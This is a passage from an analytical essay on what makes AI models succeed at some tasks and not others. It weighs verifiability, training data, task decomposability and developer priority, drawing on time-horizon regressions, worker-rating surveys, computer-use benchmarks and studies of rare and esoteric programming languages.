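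Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink predicted the index for 888 occupations from salary and seniority, which accounted for 23% of the variation. Adding each job's broad occupational group raised this to 67%, which gives a rough idea of how much of the variation lies between groups. Part of the increase comes from scoring physical tasks as zero, which lowers the average for construction jobs to 7.6. Occupational group would probably explain less of the variation among desk jobs alone.

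About a third of the variation is within domains, and researchers can use it by comparing each task only with others in its domain. This removes the effect of everything the domain's tasks share, including most of developer priority, but it also makes it impossible to estimate the effect of anything that is constant within a domain. The remaining score differences are smaller, so scoring errors make up a larger share of them. A company may also target particular tasks within a domain, most likely the ones it can check, which would still bias the comparison.

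### Combinations that no domain has

A small number of domains also limits which combinations of features anyone can observe. Four yes-or-no features make 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Counting only a High rating as a yes, the eight domains rated at the start cover six of them:

- all four features (software in common languages, competition mathematics)
- verifiability and decomposability (software in rare languages)
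- verifiability alone (sudoku)
- data alone (essays and fiction)
- priority alone (designing AI evaluations)
- none (philosophical arguments, long-term effects of a diet)

The other ten are empty. No domain has plentiful data, high priority and neat short steps but no good way to check results. Such a domain would show most directly how far AI gets without verifiability.

Empty combinations matter because very different accounts can make the same predictions for the combinations that do occur. In a hypothetical example with only two features, verifiability and priority, AI succeeds at 80% of tasks in domains with both and 10% in domains with neither. The table shows what five accounts predict.

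| Account | Neither | Verifiability only | Priority only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects add | 10% | 45% | 45% | 80% |
| The effects multiply | 10% | 28% | 28% | 80% |
| Success requires both | 10% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Only verifiability matters | 10% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Only priority matters | 10% | 10% | 80% | 80% |

All five fit the outer columns perfectly and differ only in the middle columns. One domain that is easy to check but that no company cares about can therefore do more to separate them than a thousand extra coding tasks.

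With all four features, the additive account has five unknowns, a baseline and one effect per feature. Five of the six occupied combinations are just enough to estimate them, which leaves only the sixth, coding and mathematics, to test the account. If AI did better there than the sum of the separate effects, the features would seem to reinforce each other. But four features can interact in 11 ways (six pairs, four triples and all four together), and one surplus isn't enough to tell which of them is responsible. Coding and mathematics could also share a fifth advantage that nobody has listed. Karpathy's formula, which multiplies its factors, might pass this test, but so would many rival formulas.

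Whether two features' effects add or multiply depends on the unit. If each feature makes the time horizon four times as long, their effects multiply when a researcher measures in minutes but add when the researcher counts doublings, because each feature contributes two doublings. Karpathy gave no unit for his "capability spike", so the formula makes no definite prediction here until someone chooses one.

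### Which way the causes run

The features probably affect one another, though so far we have treated them as fixed properties that affect only success. A causal graph shows such assumptions as arrows from each cause to its effect. One arrow runs from verifiability to performance, because a checker makes reinforcement learning possible. Another runs from verifiability to developer priority, because companies like to invest where training works, and a third runs from priority to performance. Verifiability then affects performance both directly and through priority, which is called a mediator.

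In the earlier example, a point of verifiability added 2 percentage points directly and 4 through priority. If companies invest in a domain *because* it is easy to check, those 4 points are a real effect of verifiability, and 6 is the right estimate of the effect of inventing a good checker for a new domain. Controlling for priority (including it in the regression) removes those 4 points. The remaining 2 are the effect a checker would have if investment stayed the same.

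Priority could also cause verifiability, since companies pay for answer keys and test suites in the domains they care about, as Wei's argument about making tasks easier to verify implies. Under this causal graph, the 4 points are due to priority, and a researcher has to control for priority to get the right answer. The two graphs require opposite procedures, yet they can produce exactly the same correlations between verifiability, priority and success, so even unlimited data of this kind couldn't identify which graph is right. Evidence about timing could help, such as whether a domain had good automatic checks before companies began spending on it. Causation probably runs in both directions, in which case a single regression wouldn't cleanly estimate either effect.

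Controlling for priority can even distort the estimated direct effect of verifiability. Economic value also attracts investment, so a hard-to-check domain that still gets high priority is probably unusually valuable. Designing AI evaluations looks like an example. If value also improves performance in some other way, perhaps because paying customers generate useful data, then among high-priority domains the hard-to-check ones will do better than their verifiability alone would predict, and the regression will understate how much verifiability matters.

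Data abundance is also hard to isolate as a predictor, because people use AI more where it works well, and their use creates more data. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe a 2026 model of this loop by the economists Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia. In the model, doing a task generates training data, the data improves the algorithm, and the better algorithm increases the task's output, which generates more data. Verifiability and the density of reward signals are the main influences on how useful the data is, so in the model they also affect how much data there is.

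Suppose data had no effect on success, but each extra point of success attracted half a point of data. If the other influences on each were unrelated and equally variable, a regression of success on data would still give a coefficient of 0.5 ÷ (0.5² + 1) = 0.4. Counting only data that existed before AI was useful for a task would remove most of this error, though it would miss data that companies have since bought or made.

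### Computer use in 2025 and now

Computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software by clicking and typing, is a real example of these problems. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared leading models' time horizons across nine existing benchmarks. Models could handle software, mathematics and science questions that take people roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on OSWorld and WebArena, which test the use of desktop software and websites.

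The exact ratio is uncertain. For benchmarks that published only an overall score, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on its own software tasks, then found the horizon that would produce the score. For OSWorld, it took human times from recorded demonstrations and lengthened them, because people had succeeded at only 72.36% of the tasks. METR called any individual benchmark's result fairly noisy, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

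OSWorld has programs that check whether the agent achieved the required result, so this gap is good evidence that verifiability was not sufficient at the time to make AI good at a task. It is much weaker evidence about whether verifiability was necessary, or how much it contributed. METR noted that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so verifiability hardly varied across its sample, and *v* in the standard error formula was close to zero. Computer-use tasks may also have been less verifiable in the sense relevant to training, since each attempt requires a running copy of the software and takes much longer than checking a number against an answer key.

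The gap has several other possible explanations. OSWorld found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of 550 sampled failures, often after the agent had planned the right steps. This suggests weak perception, which none of the four explanations includes. But agents on WebArena could read a page's underlying structure as text and still had short horizons, so poor aim probably wasn't the whole problem. Models may also have trained on few recordings of people using software, and companies may have put less effort into this skill. METR had few domains with short horizons to compare, so it could not separate these possibilities. It also thought researchers might tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which would make its sample of benchmarks unrepresentative.

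AI agents have since become much better at computer use. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces official results on a revised version of OSWorld, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026 and the best agent at 90.2%. Both scores are well above the human success rate in the original study. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals and used language models to judge each subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this version, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

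Agents still have plenty of room to improve on OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* defines the partial score as the fraction of checkpoints an agent reaches, while the strict score counts only tasks where the agent passes every checkpoint. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% on the partial score and 41.7% on the strict one, in a run with modified tasks and grading. Agents therefore do most of a long computer task much more often than they finish it without a mistake.

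These percentages don't show whether the *relative* gap with software has closed. In early 2025 the horizons were very roughly 2 minutes for computer use and 100 minutes for software, and METR found them growing at similar rates. If both had doubled every four months until November 2026, computer use would have reached about an hour and software about 53 hours. The gap would still be fiftyfold, but models would easily handle the original OSWorld because most of its tasks take a person a few minutes.

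The cause of the improvement is also hard to identify, because several things changed together. Companies put more effort into computer use, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called "a particularly important part of what's new" in GPT-6 Astra (Fortune, 2026). Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite reports of startups building virtual workplaces with email and a web browser to train agents, and of Meta recording its employees' mouse movements and keystrokes as training data. Perception also improved. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right item on a crowded screen, OpenAI's score rose from 76.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 92.7% with GPT-6 Astra. OSWorld had an automatic check throughout, so the check can't explain the timing of the progress, though it may have made the extra effort more effective.

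Changing one factor while keeping the tasks fixed gives a cleaner comparison. Artificial Analysis did this for the interface by having models do its office tasks either through the screen or with code tools. The top models scored only about 2 percentage points higher with code, but scores of 98% leave almost no room for a larger difference. The cost difference is more informative. Working through the screen cost two to three times as much as using code.

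## Regressions of AI success on task features

Several groups have regressed actual AI results on task features, but none had scores for all four. Most used how long a task takes a skilled person, sometimes with ratings of how awkward the task is. These regressions give only indirect evidence about verifiability and decomposability, and their results depend heavily on how researchers chose and graded the tasks.

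### Length and messiness in METR's tasks

METR's time horizons come from a regression on task length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, ran 16 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks, with about eight attempts at each. For each model they fitted this equation:

*log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t)*

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so it is 0 at 50% and about 1.39 at 80%. Here *t* is the time skilled people took, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Task length accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates.

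Kwa and colleagues suspected that real work is harder than their tasks in ways that task length doesn't measure. They listed 16 yes-or-no "messiness" factors, and two contractors and a researcher marked which ones applied to each of the longer tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

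On the 97 tasks of METR's main software suite, each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points below that predicted from the task's length. On this estimate, a task with a messiness score of 8 would have a success rate nearly 40 points lower than a task of the same length with average messiness. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not explain.

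Several of the factors are close to the explanations at issue here. For example, a task may give the agent no way to check its answer or score while it works, or no easy way to return to the starting state. But the regression uses only the total, so it can't show whether missing feedback matters more than, say, an opponent who exploits mistakes. It also can't test the kind of verifiability that matters most for training, because a program scored every task. Kwa and colleagues noticed that two of the hardest tasks for their length involve guessing a hidden function when each probe is costly. That fits the idea that feedback matters, though two examples are weak evidence.

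The estimated effect of messiness is probably too large. Kwa and colleagues chose factors partly because they expected them to trouble current models, and they acknowledge that this would strengthen the correlation. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so the estimate depends on adjusting for length correctly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AIs instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty for AI barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and was close to linear elsewhere. Lengthening a task from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight-line adjustment misjudges difficulty at some lengths, and part of that error could appear as an effect of messiness.

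Messiness could also distort the estimated effect of length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to over 20 hours. The topics and degrees of messiness that happen to be common at a given length therefore strongly influence the result.

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critic argued that METR should have led with the messier half of its tasks, because no model succeeded at more than 30% of them. That figure isn't adjusted for task length, so it overstates how much of the difficulty is due to messiness. It also covers only one date, and both halves were improving at a similar pace. Among tasks of under an hour, the success rate rose by about 40 percentage points in each half between January 2023 and May 2025. If the messier tasks had been much harder to train on, success on them should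 have risen more slowly. This is some evidence that messiness lowered success rates without slowing progress, though training on tidy tasks may also have improved performance on messy ones.

### What workers accept

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from MIT FutureTech, asked workers to judge language models' answers. The researchers used GPT-4 to pick out tasks from the O\*NET list on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, and GPT-5 to write short, self-contained examples of each. Then 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered these examples in up to 700 words.

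People with at least six months' experience in the occupation each rated five answers on a scale from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more means a manager would accept the answer without edits. The final data contain 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 examples, drawn from 6,648 tasks. 60% of answers scored at least 7, and 27% scored 9, meaning they were better than an average worker's output.

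The table shows nine of the 22 job families. The slope is the change in log-odds when a task takes ten times as long.

| Job family | Success rate | Average length (hours) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | 16.3 | −0.24 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 | −0.34 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 | −0.29 |
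| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 | −0.18 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 | −0.28 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 | −0.14 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 | 0.06 (not significant) |

Computer and mathematical work has a success rate 4.4 points below the overall average. This equals the rate for business and finance, and only three families score lower. Task length explains some of this gap, because computing tasks take about twice as long as the average task. Based on the slope across the whole sample, that would lower the success rate by roughly 2 points.

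This result supports the suspicion that AI's lead in coding partly reflects its strength on work that automatic tests cover. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the survey also removed much of what makes software work distinctive. The models answered each written question once and couldn't open files, run code or fix errors, as a coding agent can, and 700 words is too little for a substantial program.

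The differences between families also depend on who rated the answers. Programmers rated the computing answers and mechanics rated the repair answers, so AI would look worse at a profession's work if its members rated more strictly. The first screening kept only tasks with a meaningful text component, so the 69.0% for installation and repair describes the written side of the job, not physical repairs.

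Comparisons between models are more reliable, since each worker rated several models on the same example. Models released in 2025 beat older ones by similar amounts in most job families, with no sign of a larger gain in computing. The same limits apply here, because improvements in running and repairing code would hardly have shown up in the survey.

### Why the two slopes differ

Success falls with task length in both studies, but far more steeply in METR's. In the METR study, Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is 4 to 6 times shorter than the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The log-odds of success fall by 1.39 between those two lengths. A factor of 5 is 2.32 doublings, so the log-odds fall by about 1.39 ÷ 2.32 = 0.6 per doubling of task length. That is about 2.0 per tenfold increase (3.32 doublings), compared with 0.27 in the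 MIT data.

The next table applies each slope to a task that AI completes 60% of the time.

| Estimate | Fall in log-odds per tenfold increase | Success on a task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| METR, individual models | about 2.0 | 17% |
| METR's data, as re-estimated by Mertens and colleagues | 1.08 | 34% |
| MIT, computer and mathematical | 0.29 | 53% |
| MIT, all tasks | 0.27 | 53% |

Mertens and colleagues got a slope of only 1.08 from METR's own data, probably because they fitted one curve to all the models together. For example, two models could both have a slope of 2.0 but horizons of 1 minute and 100 minutes. They would succeed on 12% and 88% of 10-minute tasks, which averages 50%, and on 2% and 50% of 100-minute tasks, which averages 26%. A curve through those averages has a slope of only about 1.05. Pooling doesn't explain why the MIT curve is flat, because the MIT slopes for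 individual models were mostly no steeper than the combined one. METR's slopes are about seven times as steep as MIT's for individual models and four times as steep for the combined curves.

**Domain** doesn't seem to explain why the survey's curve is flatter than METR's. METR tested mostly software and the survey covered nearly every occupation, but the survey's computing tasks have a slope of 0.29 (standard error 0.06), almost the same as the slope for all its tasks.

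METR's very short tasks don't explain it either. Some take only a few seconds, while most of the survey's tasks take between one and ten hours, but when Mertens and colleagues removed METR's shortest tasks, the slope only fell from 1.08 to 0.99. Nguyen and Fithian's curve makes the puzzle slightly harder, because it is flat between 2 and 30 minutes and steeper at the lengths of most of the survey's tasks.

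Errors in the reported durations could explain more of the gap than Mertens and colleagues allow. Random error in a predictor flattens its estimated slope. They calculated that reducing the slope from 1.08 to 0.27 would take a median error of a factor of 5.5, which they considered implausible. But their simulation treats the reported durations as correct and adds errors to them. If the reports already contain errors, true durations vary less than reported ones, and smaller errors are enough to flatten the slope that much.

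Random error in a predictor multiplies its slope by approximately the share of the predictor's variance that is real. To shrink the slope from 1.08 to 0.27, that share would have to be 0.27 ÷ 1.08 = 25%. About a tenth of the reported durations were half an hour or less, and about a tenth were 25 hours or more. With that spread, I roughly estimate that a median error of a factor of about 2.4 would be enough to shrink the slope that much.

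An error of that size is easy to believe, because the durations are workers' estimates of untimed work. Kwa and colleagues had people do four software fixes that annotators had judged to take under 15 minutes, and the fixes took between 8 and 84 minutes. It is harder to believe that three-quarters of the variation in reported durations is noise, so error in the estimates probably explains only part of the gap.

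Random errors in the ratings would also flatten the curve, but not enough to explain the survey's slope. If a quarter of all accept-or-reject decisions were wrong at random, a true slope of 2.0 would still lower the observed success rate from 60% to 37% for a task ten times as long, whereas the survey's slope implies a fall to only 53%.

Grading differs in a more systematic way. METR's grading program counts an attempt as a success only if it meets a threshold based on human performance, so one fault in a long piece of work can fail the whole task. In the survey, a worker who reads a short answer may miss such a fault or consider it too minor to matter. Mertens and colleagues note that the 700-word limit should, if anything, have hurt models on long tasks and made the curve steeper. But the limit also restricts how much can go wrong. A job that takes a person 20 hours may involve finding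 information, trying things and correcting mistakes, whereas the survey supplied the information and asked for one or two pages.

Task selection probably adds to this. METR avoids long tasks that are just many short ones in a row. The survey didn't filter these out, so some of its ten-hour tasks may be barely harder than one-hour tasks.

Mertens and colleagues offer a model of the slope that shows why these reasons are hard to separate. Suppose that a task of length *T* requires a number of linked steps proportional to *T* to the power *γ*. An AI succeeds if it gets through all of them before its first fatal error. The number of steps it survives varies from attempt to attempt, with a spread of *σ* on a logarithmic scale. Then:

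*log-odds of success = constant − (γ ÷ σ) × log₁₀ T*

The curve is flat if longer tasks involve few extra linked steps (a small *γ*), meaning the work is highly decomposable. It is also flat if success depends on many things besides length (a large *σ*), such as the topic or the mood of the rater. The regression estimates only the ratio *γ*/*σ*, so a flat slope by itself isn't good evidence of decomposability.

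Grading and task selection together are the most likely explanation, and errors in the reported durations probably flatten the curve further. Applying the survey's procedure to METR's software tasks, or having workers judge complete results from METR's agents, would help test this explanation.

When success rates fall only slowly with task length, a modest improvement in success can look like an enormous increase in time horizon. In the MIT data for leading models, each year of newer releases raised the log-odds of success by 0.411, while each tenfold increase in task length lowered them by 0.308. A year's progress was therefore worth 0.411 ÷ 0.308 = 1.33 tenfold increases in length. At a fixed success rate, models could handle tasks about 22 times as long after a year, which is a doubling every 2.7 months, yet success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

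This is a problem for METR's comparison of computer use with software, which relied partly on assuming the same slope for both. If success falls more slowly with task length in some domains, the horizons estimated for those domains are wrong.

### What a fixed effect removes

Part of the MIT slope reflects differences between occupations. An occupation with long tasks may also have less written about it or stricter raters, and a regression on length alone would attribute all of this to length. To deal with this, Mertens and colleagues gave each occupation its own baseline, called a fixed effect:

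*log-odds of success = baseline for the occupation + b × log₁₀ T*

The slope *b* now comes only from comparing shorter and longer tasks within the same occupation. With controls for the raters' age, education and other characteristics, adding these baselines reduced the slope from 0.24 to 0.17. Nearly a third of the apparent effect of length was therefore due to differences between occupations.

Like any comparison within a domain, fixed effects remove the influence of whatever an occupation's tasks have in common, such as the level of commercial interest, even if nobody has measured it. They don't remove influences that vary within an occupation. For example, an accountant's longer tasks may be less well documented or harder to check than the shorter ones, and *b* would still include the effects of those differences.

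A comparison within categories has the same weakness in *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models as assistants to a simulated person. The assistant sees what the person sees and gives instructions, for example on clearing up a laboratory safely. There are 120 tasks, 20 in each of six categories. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded at 85% of tasks that involve helping with a decision but only 20% of those that involve step-by-step guidance. A program judges success on every task from the final state of the objects, so the presence of an automatic check does not explain the 65-point difference.

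Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the need to keep track of progress and change plans. They also rescaled task length within each category, from the shortest task to the longest, and found that success dropped quickly as tasks got longer. Like a fixed effect, this rescaling keeps a category's overall difficulty from being mistaken for an effect of length. But a longer guidance task probably also has more objects to recognize and more events to remember, and the comparison can't separate their effects from that of length.

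Deliberately changing one factor is more informative than regression. Wang and colleagues let three models write notes to themselves. Success rose by 5 to 15 percentage points on finding lost objects and on warning the person before a mistake, which suggests that poor memory caused some of those failures. On planning, two of the three models scored 5 points lower. With 20 tasks in a category, 5 points is one task, so only the larger changes mean much.

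### Accurate prediction without a cause

Some researchers have tried to predict AI success as accurately as possible from a description of the task. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, did this for four coding benchmarks. They first used agents' results to give every agent an ability and every task a difficulty, so that:

*log-odds of success = ability − difficulty*

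Ge and colleagues then predicted each task's difficulty from its features. Language models rated the tasks on 15 criteria, using the problem statement, the existing code, the tests and a reference solution. One criterion was how easy it is to verify that the work was done correctly. The researchers also used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize a text.

The predictor's score is how often it ranked a success above a failure on held-out tasks, where 0.5 is chance. With only each agent's average success rate as input, it scored between 0.66 and 0.73, depending on the benchmark. Adding the task features raised this to between 0.76 and 0.84, and the best possible score for this kind of model was between 0.92 and 0.95. On two benchmarks excluded from the training data, the best scores were 0.70 and 0.74.

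So the features clearly contain information about what makes a coding task hard, but we can't tell which feature is responsible, partly because of how the weights were estimated. Ge and colleagues used ridge regression, which finds weights that predict well while keeping the sum of their squares small. Suppose that ratings for verifiability and feedback density were identical for every task, and that only verifiability mattered, with a true weight of 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 would give the same predictions. Ridge regression favors 1 and 1 over 2 and 0, because 1² + 1² = 2 is less than 2² + 0² = 4. The predictions would be excellent, but adding more feedback because of those weights would not improve AI performance.

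Real ratings are not perfectly correlated, but when they are strongly correlated, the regression weights are unreliable in much the same way. The regression can still predict success on new tasks as long as the features keep occurring together, but deciding what to change requires knowing what happens when one feature changes without the others.

A feature can even predict failure without being able to cause it. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes, embeddings of the problem statement alone scored 0.755, and including the reference solution raised the score to 0.824. Agents never see that solution, so deleting it would not make the task any easier. It helps prediction because a task that needs a complicated fix has a complicated solution. The existing code and the tests could affect difficulty directly, since agents have to work with the code and the tests decide whether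 they succeed. Ge and colleagues suspect that such materials do, but say their experiments can't show it.

The ADeLe scales, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, extend this approach well beyond coding. A language model rates the demands of each test question on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and specialist knowledge. Comparing these ratings with an AI's results gives a profile of its abilities, which predicts how it will do on new questions. One scale measures how unusual a question is, which is closer to a measure of data abundance than anything in the other studies, but none of the scales measures verifiability or developer priority.

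Such a profile can explain why a model failed a particular question, for example because the question needed more spatial reasoning than the model can manage. The four explanations concern why the model is bad at spatial reasoning in the first place. Scarce data, the lack of a good checker and a lack of interest from companies could all produce the same profile.

Automatic checks can appear to reduce success in this kind of data. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACET*, generated 6,078 tasks that an agent carries out by typing computer commands, with an average of about 23 checks each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 89.4% of the individual checks but fully completed only 20.9% of its 6,066 valid runs. It did better on structured data than on written documents, and worse on tasks with longer instructions or more checks. Shi and colleagues do not treat any of these properties as a cause, because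 they are correlated with one another.

The number of checks poses a further problem. An agent must pass every check, so adding one to an existing task can only lower its pass rate. A regression on these tasks would therefore associate thorough checking with worse performance. That wouldn't contradict verifier's law, which is about how much a model improves in training, because training with thorough checks could improve a model even if testing with them lowers its scores.

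Ge and colleagues suggest testing for causes by building pairs of tasks that differ in one respect. Kwa and colleagues had already tried something similar with a task that involves searching documents for a fact in "the AR report". They made a messier version by giving the files and folders meaningless names and leaving the report's name out of the question. People took 53 minutes on the messier version and 24 on the original. OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on 50% of runs of the messier version and 34% of runs of the original, although with only about a hundred runs the difference could be chance. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. The experiment changed both the file names and the wording of the question, and the wording seems to have affected the model more.

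## Rare programming languages: checkable tasks with little training data

Programming languages provide pairs of tasks that differ mainly in how much training data is available. A researcher can ask a model to write the same program in Python and in Racket, which has about a thousandth as many public code repositories, and run both programs on the same inputs. The check is equally fast and reliable in both languages, so verifiability stays fixed while data abundance falls. Models do much worse in Racket, and they can fail almost completely in languages with even less public code, so a good checker is not enough to make AI strong.

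### Scores against the amount of public code

Most of this research starts from the benchmark *MultiPL-E* (2022), which translates two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, and their tests into 18 other languages. Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI, matched or beat its Python score in several of those languages.

Results differ for languages with far less code. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on the same 227 hard problems in each of nine languages. Two of the languages, Gleam and MoonBit, had their first stable releases in 2024, too late for the models' training data to include much code in them. The table shows how often the models' first attempt passed every test.

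| Language | Public GitHub repositories | Average of four models | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 77% | 70–89% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 71% | 59–86% |
| R | 981,000 | 56% | 40–80% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 63% | 55–69% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 49% | 27–84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 55% | 45–73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 36% | 28–52% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0.5% | 0.2–1.0% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9% | 0.9–1.1% |

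These models are old by now, so the pattern across languages matters more than the success rates themselves. The languages rank the same by success as by public code, except for three neighbouring pairs that swap places (a rank correlation of 0.95). But the relationship is far from linear. Racket has about a thousandth of Python's code and still has half its success rate. Gleam had just 560 repositories before March 2024, about a fortieth of Racket's number, and its success rate is close to zero. The log-odds of success fall by about 0.6 for each tenfold drop in code between Python and Racket, and by about 3 between Racket and Gleam.

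The collapse probably comes from syntax errors, because a program with one fails every test even if its method is good. Giagnorio and colleagues found that about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in the two new languages were syntax errors. In the established languages the share was typically below 10%, though it was around 30% in Java, which is wordy.

The reasoning model o3-mini solved about 20 percentage points more of the hard problems than GPT-4o across the seven established languages, but did no better than GPT-4o in Gleam or MoonBit. A model seems to need some minimum knowledge of a language before better reasoning helps.

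This is still a correlation across nine languages, but Giagnorio and colleagues also changed the training data directly. They continued the pretraining of two open Qwen models on about 28 million tokens (fragments of text) of Gleam and 14 million of MoonBit, compared with trillions in an ordinary pretraining run. Success on the hard problems rose to about 15%. It passed 25% when they also restored the models' ability to follow instructions by adding the difference between the weights of an instruction-tuned model and its base version. The problems and tests stayed the same, and they used no reinforcement learning. I think this is stronger evidence than the table that data abundance matters.

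Benchmarks of real software fixes also cover several languages, but the tasks aren't matched across languages. In 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses Python projects, and 47.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual. The bugs come from different projects, so the 18.5-point gap combines the effect of language with differences in bug difficulty. Giagnorio and colleagues used short functions partly because equivalent real bugs are hard to find in several languages.

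### Languages that almost nobody uses

Esoteric languages, which people design as puzzles or jokes, have even less training data. Brainfuck has only eight commands, each one character long, and a Whitespace program consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. The top models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in five esoteric languages, even with the documentation in the prompt and up to five rounds of correction.

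Those scores soon went out of date. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same problems to models working as agents, which could save files, run programs any number of times and submit up to three answers. The repository counts below include only repositories tagged with the language's name, so they aren't comparable with those in the earlier table. Python has 684,596 such repositories.

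| Language | Tagged repositories | GPT-5.4, best result without an agent's tools | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Kimi K2.5 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 5.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 31.3% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 6.3% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 went from 0% to 100% in Whitespace without further training once it could test its programs with an interpreter. Scarce training data had limited only what it could write without testing. Weaker models could not do the same. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified (76.8% against 78.2%), but averaged 11.3% on the esoteric languages against GPT-5.4's 99.7%.

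Much of the agents' success depended on their ability in more common languages. For Brainfuck and Befunge-98 problems, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote a Python program that printed the code in the target language. When Sharma and colleagues banned this, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus. Writing the code-printing program in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as writing it in Python. The number of Brainfuck repositories therefore greatly understates how much relevant training data the models had.

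It is also unclear how much of the original gap was due to scarcity, because esoteric languages are hard by design. Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty can't be the main cause, since AI has solved olympiad problems and open research questions. But models know the notation of those problems well, and a model with equal exposure to Brainfuck and Python might still find Brainfuck harder. The repository counts don't resolve the question either, because Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98, yet without agents Whitespace had the worst result and Befunge-98 the best. Sharma and Chopra accept that a causal claim would need an experiment, such as inventing a small language of matched complexity and varying how much of it models see in training.

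### Adding practice against tests

The opposite experiment keeps the language fixed and adds reinforcement learning against tests. This used to require separate datasets and testing software for each language. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) avoids that by using only problems in which a program reads input and prints an answer. The checker tests only the printed answer, so it works for any language once a researcher has written a few lines specifying how to run the code.

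For each of 5,369 competition problems, the model writes 32 programs. A program scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, and training raises the probability of programs that score above the average for their problem. If all 32 fail, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained separate copies of two Qwen 3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, for each of five languages, then tested the copies on different competition problems. The shares of public code come from The Stack v2, a large collection in which Python makes up 3.56%.

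| Language | Share of public code | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 0.53% | 11% | 23% | 11% | 25% |
| R | 0.35% | 10% | 15% | 9% | 19% |
| Julia | 0.10% | 10% | 22% | 9% | 25% |
| Fortran | 0.07% | 0% | 15% | 0% | 17% |
| OCaml | 0.5% or less | 1% | 7% | 0% | 7% |

After practice on a few thousand checkable problems, the 4B model did better in Fortran than it had in Lua before practice, although Lua has over seven times as much public code. But the model also improved in Lua with practice, so Lua's lead over Fortran shrank only from 11 points to 8.

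Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the models more about the language than about solving problems. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues had another model classify the bugs in samples of OCaml code. Syntax errors appeared in 55% of programs before training and 35% after, and misuse of built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. Logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, perhaps because shallower mistakes had hidden them before. So reinforcement learning taught the models some of what they would normally learn from existing code.

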